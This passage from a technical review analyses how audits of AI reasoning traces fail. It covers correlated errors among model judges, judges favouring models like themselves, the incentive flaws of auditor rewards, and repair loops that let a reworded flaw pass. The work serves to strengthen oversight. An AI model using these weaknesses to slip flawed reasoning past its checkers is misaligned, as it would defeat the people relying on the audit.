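This works well if C is careless. But if A and B are copies of the same model and share a blind spot that C lacks, the method treats their agreement as skill and penalises C for being right. The method assumes that, for segments with the same true verdict, one auditor's errors are unrelated to another's.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried the method on a panel of nine language models. Compared with a simple majority vote, it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on one dataset and, in the best case, raised it from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy helped no more, because the models tended to be wrong about the same items.

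### How shared errors shrink a committee

Correlation measures how strongly two auditors' errors coincide, from 0 if the errors are independent to 1 if the auditors always err together. When two auditors each miss 20% of flawed segments, both will miss 4% of them if their errors are independent and 12% if the correlation is 0.5.

Statisticians use a standard formula to express the loss of information. If one vote has variance σ², the average of k independent votes has variance σ²/k. A correlation of r between every pair multiplies that variance by 1 + (k − 1)r. The k votes therefore carry about as much information as

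k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. Seven votes with a correlation of 0.5 count as 7/4, or 1.75. However many auditors join, the total can never exceed 1/r, so at that correlation even a committee of a thousand is worth less than two independent auditors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that this number doesn't predict how often a committee will be right. A committee of excellent auditors with correlated errors may still be right more often than one of poor auditors with independent errors. The number is mainly a warning against placing too much confidence in agreement among auditors.

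### Correlated errors among language models

Kohli's panel used models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They mainly judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a segment for local validity. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the right answer. Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online shopping, used 21 judges made by combining models with different prompts.

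| Source | Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier models and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |

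None of these panels judged segments of reasoning traces, so the correlations in an audit could be higher or lower. But all of the panels lost most of their apparent independence, even though they did very different tasks.

Even a unanimous verdict can be unreliable. Kohli's nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member, at 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent votes would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others.

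Models also tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On a set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

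A panel sometimes beats all its members, as it did in *SynthAVE*. Relying on the best single model instead requires first identifying it, using some items with known answers.

More capable models tend to share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for whether models had the same developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier models from different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error nearly eight times as often as independent judges would have.

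Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes independent errors, and they suggest choosing auditors from different model families. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel, the correlations were closer, at 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different families.

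Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation more. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the average correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was 0.07. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so adding them did not always improve the vote. On one dataset, the mixed panel of 11 scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the three frontier models alone. On another, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

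People seem to make more varied errors than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human votes were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This may be too high, because the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable and takes their own majority vote as the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors in forecasting real events and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

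A committee of people and models should therefore share fewer errors than a committee of models alone, though it would still share some because both groups often overlook missing steps. Park and colleagues also found that models were inconsistent about missing steps when asked five times, so some of these misses must be partly random. An audit could catch more of them by running the same model several times and rejecting the segment if any run finds a gap, but this would also produce more false alarms.

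An auditor's vote can also depend on how similar the auditor is to the model that wrote the trace. Kim and colleagues found that a judge without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. TRUST hides which model wrote each segment, but this cannot remove the problem, because an auditor can make the same mistake as a model without knowing which model it is.

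### Sealed votes

TRUST uses sealed votes to stop auditors from copying one another. Each auditor combines a vote with a random number and publishes a hash of the two, a digital fingerprint that nobody can reverse. After the deadline, the auditors reveal their votes and random numbers, and a program checks that they match the hashes. Without the random number, anyone could compute the hashes of "pass" and "fail" and see which one an auditor had published. Anyone who fails to reveal a vote loses a deposit, which discourages auditors from waiting to see the other votes and then dropping out.

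Sealing does not make the votes statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about secret ballots, which stop voters from influencing one another but do not remove influences that voters share. Auditors can also agree on their votes privately before sealing them. If several supposedly human auditors paste the segment into the same chatbot, their sealed votes may provide no more evidence than one vote.

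### Rewards, penalties and reputation

To encourage honest work, TRUST pays a reward R to each human auditor whose vote agrees with the consensus. An auditor who disagrees may lose a penalty P. The probability of the penalty depends on the auditor's reputation r, a number between 0 and 1:

penalty probability = p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r)

After each segment, TRUST multiplies an auditor's reputation by 0.9 and adds 0.1 if the auditor's vote agreed with the consensus. Over time, the reputation approaches the share of the auditor's votes that match the consensus.

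Huang and colleagues set two conditions on these amounts:

- **R > ε/(1 − ε) × P × p_max.** This ensures that honest auditors make a profit on average, even with the worst reputation.
- **p_min ≥ δ/(1 − α), where α = P p_max/(R + P p_max).** This is meant to ensure that hostile auditors lose at least δP per segment on average. The designer chooses δ.

The example uses a reward of 6, a penalty of 8, a maximum penalty probability of 0.5 and a 30% honest error rate. The condition on R requires a reward above 1.71, so 6 easily meets it. An honest auditor earns 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5, or 3.0, per segment, while a hostile auditor who is always wrong loses 4.0 per segment.

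However, the example fails the condition on p_min. With δ at 0.2, α is 0.4 and p_min must be at least 0.33, but Huang and colleagues set it to 0.2 in 2025. In the 2026 version, they note the failure and raise p_min to 0.35, although an example earlier in that version still uses 0.2. The correction does not change the average earnings of 3.0 or the average loss of 4.0, because both calculations use the maximum penalty probability.

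Huang and colleagues conclude from these averages that an honest auditor is virtually certain to make a profit within a day. They assume 1,440 segments a day, or one a minute around the clock. A person working at Hard2Verify's pace could check about 45, and the same formula still gives at most a 0.2% chance of ending the day without a profit.

The analysis of hostile auditors is less reassuring because it assumes that they always vote wrongly. A cleverer one could vote honestly except on a segment that somebody had paid to get approved. The auditor would lose about 7 on average for that vote, made up of the 3.0 that honest work would have earned and an expected penalty of up to 4.0. A reputation of 0.7 would drop to 0.63, and the auditor could rebuild it through ordinary work.

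### Approving everything

The conditions also leave out lazy auditors. Huang and colleagues (2025) describe rubber-stamping, in which an auditor approves every segment without reading it. They note that 70% to 85% of segments are usually sound, so an auditor who does this will often be right.

Suppose that 80% of segments are sound and the consensus is always correct. At the maximum penalty probability, a rubber-stamper earns 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 per segment. An honest auditor earns 3.0 per segment and also has to check each one.

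Changing the reward or the penalty cannot reverse this order, because under TRUST's rules whoever agrees with the consensus more often earns more. The rubber-stamper agrees 80% of the time and the honest auditor 70%. If 85% of segments were sound, rubber-stamping would earn 4.5. Honest work would earn at least as much as rubber-stamping only if 70% or fewer were sound.

By TRUST's formula, a rubber-stamper's reputation would settle around 0.8, above the honest auditor's 0.7, so TRUST would penalise the rubber-stamper's wrong votes slightly less often than the honest auditor's. This contradicts Huang and colleagues, who expect rubber-stampers to profit only until their reputations fall very low.

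Even a few rubber-stampers, who approve every segment, can let many more flawed segments pass. If five honest auditors each err 30% of the time and a segment needs four approvals, they would pass 3% of flawed segments. If one of the five is a rubber-stamper, that rises to 8%, and with two it rises to 22%. Two rubber-stampers also raise the share of sound segments that pass from 53% to 78%, so the audit might seem to run more smoothly.

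### Test segments

Test segments with known flaws can catch auditors who approve everything. Huang and colleagues propose three levels of difficulty: obvious errors such as an arithmetic contradiction, subtle ones such as a reversed sign or the wrong unit, and specialist ones such as a drug the patient must not take. Honest auditors should approve fewer segments as the material gets harder, while a rubber-stamper's approval rate will stay nearly constant.

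If flawed test segments make up a share h of the work, the rubber-stamper's average earnings fall from 4.0 to 4 − 8h, which is below the honest auditor's 3.0 only when h exceeds 12.5%. If half of the test segments are sound, the share must exceed a third. Counting the effort of honest work raises these thresholds further. If checking a segment takes effort worth 1 to the auditor, flawed test segments must exceed 25% of the work.

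Fewer test segments would be enough if the penalty for failing one were larger. TRUST's expected penalty for a wrong vote is at most 4. If the penalty for approving a flawed test segment were always 40, test segments would need to be only about 3% of the work. Honest auditors would still fail 30% of them and might object to such large fines.

An audit could also dismiss rubber-stampers instead of trying to make their work unprofitable. An honest auditor with a 30% miss rate has only a 0.2% chance of approving five flawed test segments in a row, so someone who approves all five is probably not reading them. If test segments made up 2% of the work, an auditor would meet five of them in about 250 segments. The type of error in the test segments matters here too. Auditors who missed 61% of missing steps, as the online workers did, would approve five segments with missing steps in a row 8% of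 the time.

Test segments can also show which auditors share blind spots. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy, find shared errors and choose a voting rule before applying that rule to new material. When they applied their selection method to eight sets of factual claims, it chose a simple majority every time, so more elaborate rules may rarely be worth using.

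### Payment for agreement

TRUST has no true verdict to check against on ordinary segments, so it pays auditors for agreeing with one another. Suppose four of the five auditors pass the hypertension segment in the flawed stroke trace, but the fifth, a doctor, rejects it because raised creatinine is poor evidence of hypertension. TRUST records the doctor's vote as incorrect, lowers their reputation and may take 8 from their deposit.

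This can reward the wrong behaviour even when nobody conspires. The comparison between 4.0 and 3.0 assumed that the consensus was always correct, but the committee in Huang and colleagues' example rejects 61% of sound segments. If "consensus" means that committee's official verdict, and 80% of segments are sound, the average earnings are quite different:

| Behaviour of one auditor on a committee of five | Agreement with the verdict | Earnings per segment |
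|---|---|---|
| Checks honestly, with a 30% error rate | 64% | 2.4 |
| Approves everything | 45% | 0.5 |
| Rejects everything | 87% | 4.7 |

Because a pass needs four votes, rejection is the usual result and the safest vote. If "consensus" instead means the majority vote, approving everything earns 3.8 and checking honestly earns 3.4. Under either rule, an auditor can earn more by voting without reading the segment.

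An audit could avoid this by basing pay only on test segments, for which the right verdict is already known. Auditors would then have a reason to check every segment carefully, unless they learned to recognise the test segments, in which case they could check only those.

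## From segment verdicts to a verdict on the whole trace

After the committees have voted, an audit still needs a rule to turn the list of passed and failed segments into one verdict on the trace. Researchers use several rules, each based on a different idea of what makes a trace good enough.

| Rule | The trace passes if | What a pass should mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted share | Passed segments carry a large enough share of the total weight | Most of the reasoning is sound |
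| All segments | Every segment passes | The trace contains no errors, even in abandoned attempts |
| Critical path | Every segment that the answer depends on passes | The answer rests only on sound segments |
| Lowest score | The worst segment's score clears a threshold | No single segment looks too doubtful |
| Product of scores | The segments' scores, multiplied together, clear a threshold | The whole chain is probably free of errors |

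The critical-path rule comes closest to trace validity, though a chain can still be wrong when every segment on the path has passed. The last two rules need segment scores between 0 and 1, like those a process reward model produces. If segments are scored only 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, both rules reduce to the all-segments rule.

### Strict rules and averages

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, use the all-segments rule to check mathematical solutions. Their checker looks for several types of error in each step and gives the step a 1 if it finds none and a 0 otherwise. It then multiplies the step scores, so a single 0 fails the solution. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method had an F1 score of 83% for spotting flawed solutions, compared with 76% when asking the same model for a verdict directly.

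That comparison makes strict rules look better than they are, because flawed solutions were so common. Human experts found sound reasoning in only 58 of 146 solutions to problems with a definite answer, although 117 of the answers were right. On those 146, a checker that rejected everything would have an F1 score of about 75%.

A strict rule can also apply to successively longer portions of the trace. In *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a checker reads the first step, then the first two, and so on, and accepts the trace only if it accepts every portion. Each verdict assumes that the earlier steps are right, so once the checker has missed an error, the theory doesn't require its later verdicts to be correct. Auditors who judge only local validity have the same weakness.

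Different rules for combining step scores can rank the same two solutions differently. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.9, and another has nine steps that score 0.99 and one that scores 0.3. The second has the higher average, 0.92 against 0.90, although one of its steps is probably wrong. The first has the higher minimum (0.9 against 0.3) and the higher product (0.35 against 0.27). But the product also falls as a trace gets longer, so a hundred steps at 0.99 have a product of 0.37, hardly better than ten steps at 0.9. This fall is appropriate if the scores are accurate, independent probabilities, but otherwise it penalises a trace merely for its length.

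Experiments have not shown a large advantage for strict rules. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares four ways of scoring solutions to pick the best of several. Using the highest step score did badly, and using the average step score did slightly better than using the lowest. The paper still adopts the lowest score, on the principle that one error invalidates a proof. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), the geometric mean, which removes the effect of length from the product, was best or nearly best at picking from eight candidates. The share of correct steps and the position of the first error gave broadly similar improvements.

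These experiments tested an easier task than auditing. A model that picks the best of eight solutions only has to rank them, and an average can rank them well even if the top solution contains an error. An auditor usually has a single trace and must decide whether it is valid.

### Mostly right and entirely right

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) uses training objectives to explain the difference between an average rule and a strict one. An additive objective counts the correct steps, while a multiplicative objective measures whether all steps are correct. If each of 100 steps is right with probability 99%, independently of the others, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the probability that every step is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A model trained on the additive objective may therefore learn to write traces that are mostly correct but still invalid. In a small test on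 50 traces for school arithmetic problems, 16% scored at least 0.80 on the additive measure but ended in a wrong answer.

Developers still have a practical reason to use the additive objective. Training makes small changes that improve the objective, and while a model is unreliable, improving one step barely changes the probability that all the steps are right. With 100 steps at 95% accuracy, the multiplicative objective gives a learning signal only 0.6% as strong as the additive one. Emadi suggests starting with the additive objective and moving towards the multiplicative one as the model improves. The weak signal is no reason to count correct steps in an audit, because an audit only needs a verdict and nobody has to train a model on it.

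Hard2Verify shows how large the gap between step accuracy and whole-solution accuracy can be on difficult mathematics. Pandit and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only four of its 72 solutions entirely right. Solutions in the dataset have about nine steps on average, and Sonnet's are the longest. If its errors had been independent, well under 1% of its solutions would have been entirely right, rather than 6%. The errors clustered in some solutions, partly because of the dataset's strict rule on inherited mistakes.

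This clustering makes a whole solution easier to judge than its individual steps, because a checker can correctly reject a solution by finding any one of its flawed steps, or even by objecting to the wrong step. Balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on sound and on flawed items, rose from 65% on single steps to 78% on whole solutions for Qwen3-8B, and from 87% to 90% for GPT-5. Checkers don't have this advantage when a trace contains only one subtle flaw.

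### TRUST's weighted share and its bounds

TRUST's original rule is a weighted share. Huang and colleagues define

W = Σ wₛBₛ and W_β = β Σ wₛ,

and the trace passes if W is at least W_β. The sums run over all the segments. The weight wₛ reflects the type or importance of segment s, and Bₛ is 1 if the segment passes and 0 if it fails. The threshold β is the share of the total weight that must pass.

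Two standard inequalities then limit the probability that W falls below the threshold. Let pₛ be the probability that Bₛ is 1, and let μ = Σ wₛpₛ be the expected value of W. If the segment results are independent and μ is above W_β, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(W < W_β) ≤ exp[−2(μ − W_β)² / Σ wₛ²].

The bound shrinks quickly as the gap between the expected total and the threshold grows. It uses only the size of each weight, so it is simple but often loose. The Chernoff bound also uses the individual probabilities:

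P(W < W_β) ≤ exp[λW_β + Σ ln(pₛe^(−λwₛ) + 1 − pₛ)].

Here λ can be any positive number, and the value that minimizes the right-hand side gives the best bound. Suppose 100 segments have equal weight, each passes with probability 90%, and at least 80 must pass. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of failure at 13.5%, and the Chernoff bound lowers this to 1.2%. The exact probability is 0.08%.

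Both bounds concern the error of rejecting a valid trace. Huang and colleagues describe them this way, but they also present the result as a safety guarantee. Passing a flawed trace is the more important error for safety, and neither bound limits it.

With a threshold of 0.6, a trace of 20 equal segments passes if at least twelve segments pass. If perfect auditors find errors in eight segments and reject them, the trace still passes, even if the final answer depends on all eight. The Chernoff bound is zero with perfect auditors because they would never reject a valid trace, but it does not rule out accepting a flawed one like this.

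In 2025, Huang and colleagues plotted how often flawed traces pass at different thresholds, and they report a range of thresholds in which overall accuracy exceeds 99.99%. In the 2026 version, that range is 0.55 to 0.75. Such accuracy is possible only if nearly all the flawed traces in the calculation have errors in a large share of their segments. Even at a threshold of 0.75, if every segment verdict is correct, a trace fails only when flawed segments carry more than a quarter of its weight.

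The rule also gives the human auditors almost no influence on the verdict. Suppose again that programs check 65 of 100 segments, models check 28, and people check the remaining seven, which are the hardest and most expensive to check. With equal weights, people could reject all seven and 93% of the weight would still pass. Giving those seven more weight helps only a little. At a threshold of 0.75, each would need about four and a half times the weight of the others for all seven rejections together to fail the trace. If the seven have equal weights, one rejection can never fail the trace by itself, however large those weights are, because each segment carries at most a seventh of the total.

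### An error in the main theorem

The main theorem in the 2026 paper uses Hoeffding's inequality to choose a safe threshold, but it puts the variance of W where the inequality needs the sum of squared weights. For N traces and a tolerated probability ε of wrongly rejecting any of them, Huang and colleagues require

μ − W_β ≥ √(½ Var(W) ln(N/ε)).

The variance is Σ wₛ²pₛ(1 − pₛ). Since pₛ(1 − pₛ) is never more than a quarter, the variance is at most a quarter of the sum of squared weights, and usually much less. The theorem therefore allows a gap that is too small.

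In the example with 100 equal segments, the variance is 9 and the sum of squared weights is 100. For 1,000 valid traces and a tolerance of 1%, the theorem requires a gap of 7.2 segments. The gap in the example is ten, so according to the theorem, the chance that the audit rejects any of the traces is at most 1%. The real chance is about 55%. With the correct term, the sum of squared weights, the gap would have to be 24 segments, so the threshold could be no higher than 66%.

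Replacing the variance with the sum of squared weights would repair the theorem, but the theorem would still cover only wrongly rejected traces and assume that segment results are independent. If one model checks most segments and is too strict about a certain style of argument, its false alarms will be concentrated in traces written in that style.

### The added critical-path rule

The 2026 version of TRUST keeps the weighted share but also counts a trace as valid only if it meets three conditions. Every segment on the critical path must pass, no contradiction may remain unresolved, and no segment may still count as the root of an error after attempts to repair it. Huang and colleagues do not explain how these conditions combine with the weighted share. If both apply, the share has little effect on the verdict.

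The third condition in effect requires every segment to pass, including those in abandoned attempts, because inherited failures all lead back to a root and no roots may remain. That makes the first condition redundant and turns the rule into the all-segments rule. Requiring only the first two conditions would avoid rejecting traces for mistakes the model had already dropped, but the verdict would then depend heavily on the graph.

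The Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds limit only the chance that the weighted total is too low, so they do not cover any of this. A valid trace can easily reach the required share and still fail the stricter rule. In an example with the same split of 65 program, 28 model and seven human segments, all segments are on the critical path, each model segment has a committee of three members with a 5% error rate each, and the programs make no mistakes. If human committees pass 84.7% of sound segments, as Huang and colleagues state, only 26% of valid traces would pass. If they pass 39.1%, which is what the paper's formula gives, about 0.1% would.

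Repairs make more traces pass, but some will pass only because the auditors missed an error. TRUST sends a failed segment back to the model with the auditors' criticism, audits the new version, and by default repeats this for up to five rounds. If the model only rewords the flaw, and each new committee has an independent 20% chance of missing it, the probability that at least one of five committees passes it is 67%. Balcan and colleagues argue that rejecting correct reasoning is often less harmful than accepting an error, because a system can ask the model to try again. That is true for sound reasoning, but each new attempt also gives an error another chance to pass.

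### How false alarms add up

A strict rule works only if auditors raise very few false alarms. If an auditor wrongly rejects each sound segment independently with probability f, a trace of n sound segments passes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False-alarm rate | 10 sound segments all pass | 100 all pass | 500 all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |

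A false-alarm rate of 1% per segment would be excellent compared with the auditors described so far, but it would make an audit reject nearly two thirds of valid 100-segment traces. This is probably why a weighted share looks attractive. It allows a valid trace to pass despite a few false alarms, but it also allows a trace with a few real errors to pass.

In practice, false alarms may accumulate more slowly than the table suggests. GPT-5 wrongly rejected about 6% of the sound steps in Hard2Verify. If its false alarms were independent, it would have passed fewer than 60% of sound nine-step solutions. But the scores Pandit and colleagues report for whole solutions imply that it passed at least 86% of the sound ones. Its false alarms may have been concentrated in a few solutions, or in the sound steps of solutions that also contained errors. Either way, a developer should measure how often sound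 traces pass rather than calculate it from the rate for single segments.

A second opinion can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a segment fails only if two independent auditors both reject it, and each has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20%. The combined false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, and 99% of valid 100-segment traces pass. But a flaw now escapes if either auditor misses it, so the miss rate rises to 36%, though it would rise less with a more accurate second auditor.

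### What a pass is worth

The chance that a passed trace is flawed depends on the auditors' error rates and on what fraction of traces were flawed before the audit.

Suppose each trace has 100 segments and a fifth of traces contain exactly one flawed segment. For each segment, the committee's false-alarm rate is 0.1% and its miss rate is 20%. All 100 segments must pass. Out of 1,000 traces, the numbers are:

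- **Sound traces:** There are 800. Each passes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so about 724 pass.
- **Flawed traces:** There are 200. For one to pass, the committee must miss the flaw and raise no false alarm on the other 99 segments. The probability is 0.2 × 0.999⁹⁹, or 18.1%, so about 36 pass.

Of the 760 traces that pass, 36 are flawed, so the audit has reduced the share of flawed traces from one in five to about one in 21. It has also rejected 240 traces, of which 76 (32%) were sound.

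Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Sound traces that pass | Passed traces that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 4.8% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 37% | 4.8% |
| Miss rate of 10% | 90% | 2.4% |
| Miss rate of 61% | 90% | 13% |
| 5% of traces flawed | 90% | 1.0% |
| 50% of traces flawed | 90% | 17% |
| Two flaws in each flawed trace | 90% | 1.0% |
| Weighted share of 75% instead of all segments | almost 100% | 20% |

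The false-alarm rate has almost no effect on what a pass is worth. False alarms remove sound and flawed traces in nearly equal proportions, so they mostly cancel out. If π is the share of traces with one flaw, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

P(flawed, given a pass) = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

False alarms determine whether the audit is usable. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the audit would reject 692 of the 1,000 traces, and 73% of those would be sound. At GPT-5's 6% rate on Hard2Verify, only about two of the 800 sound traces would pass if false alarms were independent.

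Auditors have the most control over the miss rate, and halving it roughly halves the share of passing traces that are flawed. The miss rate also varies with the type of error. The 61% in the table is the online workers' miss rate for missing steps. An audit that catches 80% of flaws overall could therefore do much worse on a model that tends to skip steps.

A second flaw makes a flawed trace much easier to catch, but only if the committee has a separate chance to catch that flaw. Two errors with the same cause, or an error and a step that inherits it, may count as only one chance. In the last row, under a weighted share, a trace with a single flaw passes almost regardless of what the auditors find, so the user learns practically nothing about such traces from the audit.

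### Measuring the share of flawed traces

The 4.8% depends on three assumed numbers. A developer could instead have experts fully check some of the traces that passed and count the flawed ones. To show with 90% confidence that at most 5% of passed traces are flawed, the experts would need to check 45 and find no flaws. If the true share were 4.8%, all 45 would be flawless only about 11% of the time. At Hard2Verify's pace of about 16 minutes per step, checking 45 traces of 100 segments each would take roughly 1,200 hours.

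*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studied how well statistical guarantees work with so few labels. The experiments used about 37,000 traces from seven small open models, mostly on school arithmetic. The study scored each trace using signals such as the probabilities a model gave to its own words, then used a threshold on the score to decide which traces to accept. It counted a trace as wrong if its final answer was wrong, so the results do not measure flawed reasoning behind right answers.

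Balaji uses the same kind of guarantee as Jung and colleagues, where α is the highest tolerated error rate among accepted traces and δ is the risk that the guarantee fails. If the labelled examples support a threshold, the method issues a certificate. Otherwise it accepts nothing, which counts as a success. With α and δ both at 10% and 20 candidate thresholds, the method needs at least 51 accepted examples without an error before it can issue a certificate. With α at 5%, it needs 104, which is more than most of Balaji's sets contained.

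A method that rarely issues certificates can satisfy its guarantee and still mislead its users. If the guarantee allows false certificates in 10% of runs and the method issues certificates in only 5%, every certificate could be false. In simulations where the true error rate was known, the standard method issued a false certificate in at most 0.3% of runs. But in one setting it issued certificates in only 0.4% of runs, and 69% of those were false. For most of the false certificates, the error rate was close to the target, typically 4% to 12% above it in relative terms. Balaji recommends reporting, alongside the guarantee, how often a method issues a certificate.

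Certificates were rarer when targets were harder. When the target was three quarters of the model's usual error rate, the standard method issued a certificate in at most 10% of runs for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and signal. An improved method fixes its thresholds in advance and starts testing where a certificate first becomes possible. It raised the average share of accepted traces from 5% to 16%.

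A certificate also stops being valid when the traces change. Balaji applied thresholds set on arithmetic to other subjects. In 45 of the 72 combinations, the model's usual error rate on the new subject was above the target, and the error rate among accepted traces exceeded the target in 40 of those. In the other 27, where the new subject was easier, it never did. Choosing traces by their score caused a similar problem. In one case, picking the highest-scoring of 32 traces raised the error rate among accepted traces from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. TRUST's repairs also select for traces the auditors approve, so an error rate measured on first drafts may not hold for repaired ones.

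### Keeping only the supported part of a trace

In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) use labelled examples to decide which part of a trace to keep. They apply conformal prediction, a family of methods that uses past errors to give a guarantee about new cases without assuming a particular probability distribution. They aim for "coherent factuality", meaning that every claim must follow from the question, established facts and the claims kept before it.

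The method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and draws a graph of which claims support which.
2. Each claim gets a risk score. A claim is riskier if it seldom appears when a model answers the same question five more times.
3. The method removes every claim whose risk is above a threshold, and then every claim that relied on a removed one.
4. On labelled examples, it finds the threshold at which an error first survives the filter. It then sets a threshold strict enough to work for nearly all of them. With 50 examples and a 10% error target, it must work for at least 46.

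If new answers resemble the labelled ones, the kept part has at least a 90% chance of being free of errors. On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% while keeping about 80% of the claims.

The filter may remove the final answer, so this is not yet a verdict on the trace. At the 90% setting, only 64% of the error-free outputs still contained a correct answer. An auditor could choose to pass only the traces whose answers survive, but the 90% rate would not apply to those traces. Out of 100 outputs, about 58 would be error-free and still contain an answer. If the ten outputs with errors also kept their answers, about 15% of the traces that passed would be flawed.

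Researchers disagree about how much the guarantee depends on the graph. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that it assumes true logical dependencies, which may not be available. Rubin-Toles and colleagues reply in effect that a poor graph may make the method remove too much but cannot break the 90% minimum. Their argument holds if people judge each kept set of claims directly, but it is less secure if people judge single claims and the graph supplies the rest. The second dataset was judged the latter way, and its results matched the intended levels less closely. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also found that GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for longer answers, which is a serious limitation for traces with hundreds of segments.

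The filter can also remove every claim. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, found that on one question-answering dataset it kept 17% of claims on average and often none. Their alternative scores the whole graph after each addition while the model is still writing, and stops when the score crosses a calibrated threshold. Their "no-false" guarantee limits the chance that the output contains any wrong claim, and their "no-miss" guarantee limits the chance that it leaves out a correct one. An audit for validity needs the no-false guarantee, because an output with a no-miss guarantee may contain errors, just like a trace that passes on a weighted share. The method also has to control the writing, so a developer could use it but an outside auditor with a finished trace could not.

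All these methods need reliable labels for the calibration examples. To save human work, *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) uses a language model, given the official solution, to label individual claims. The resulting guarantee covers only agreement with that model.

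## Errors that no single segment shows

Every rule for combining verdicts depends on auditors who each report on one segment. Some errors lie in how the segments fit together, so a trace can fail even if every auditor is right about every segment. This can happen in several ways:

- The model misreads the problem. A question asks how many more apples Anna has than Ben, and the trace works out how many they have together. Every sum is right.
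- It leaves out a case. No auditor can reject a segment that does not exist, such as the missing rule on ages 65 to 74 in the flawed stroke trace.
- Two segments conflict. One segment of a travel plan notes that a museum closes on Mondays, and a later one books a visit for Monday because the morning is free.
- Small doubts add up. If each of 20 inferences in a row is 97% likely to hold, an auditor could reasonably pass any one of them, but the chance that all 20 hold is only 54%.
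- A term changes its meaning partway through.

Suppose a clinic asks whether its fridge has room for a month's supply of a vaccine. Early in the trace, the model writes that the clinic needs 600 vials and the supplier sells them in units of ten, so the clinic should order 60 units. An auditor checks the division and passes the segment. Much later, the model writes that a unit takes up 20 ml, so 60 units need 1.2 litres and will fit in the 5 litres available. Another auditor knows that a vial takes up about 20 ml, assumes that "unit" means a vial, and passes that segment too. But 600 vials need 12 litres, so the order will not fit.

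### Wrong answers from steps rated correct

Of the 50 school arithmetic traces in Emadi's test, eight had wrong answers despite step scores of at least 0.80, and in six of those the check had rated every step correct. These traces had between 23 and 48 steps.

The check was a crude automatic rule that tested only whether the numbers in intermediate calculations were consistent. It could not detect a misread problem or a mistake in picking out the final answer, and Emadi calls the results illustrative. An auditor who had the original question might have caught some of the six, so the test does not show how often sound segments lead to a wrong answer. The test is most relevant to segments that only a program checks, because confirming that a sum is correct does not establish that the problem called for it.

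### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested how well people judge an argument when each person sees only one step. The experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, was part of Ought's work on factored cognition, the idea that a group can do complex intellectual work even if each member has very little context.

An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations. An argument passed only if every step passed.

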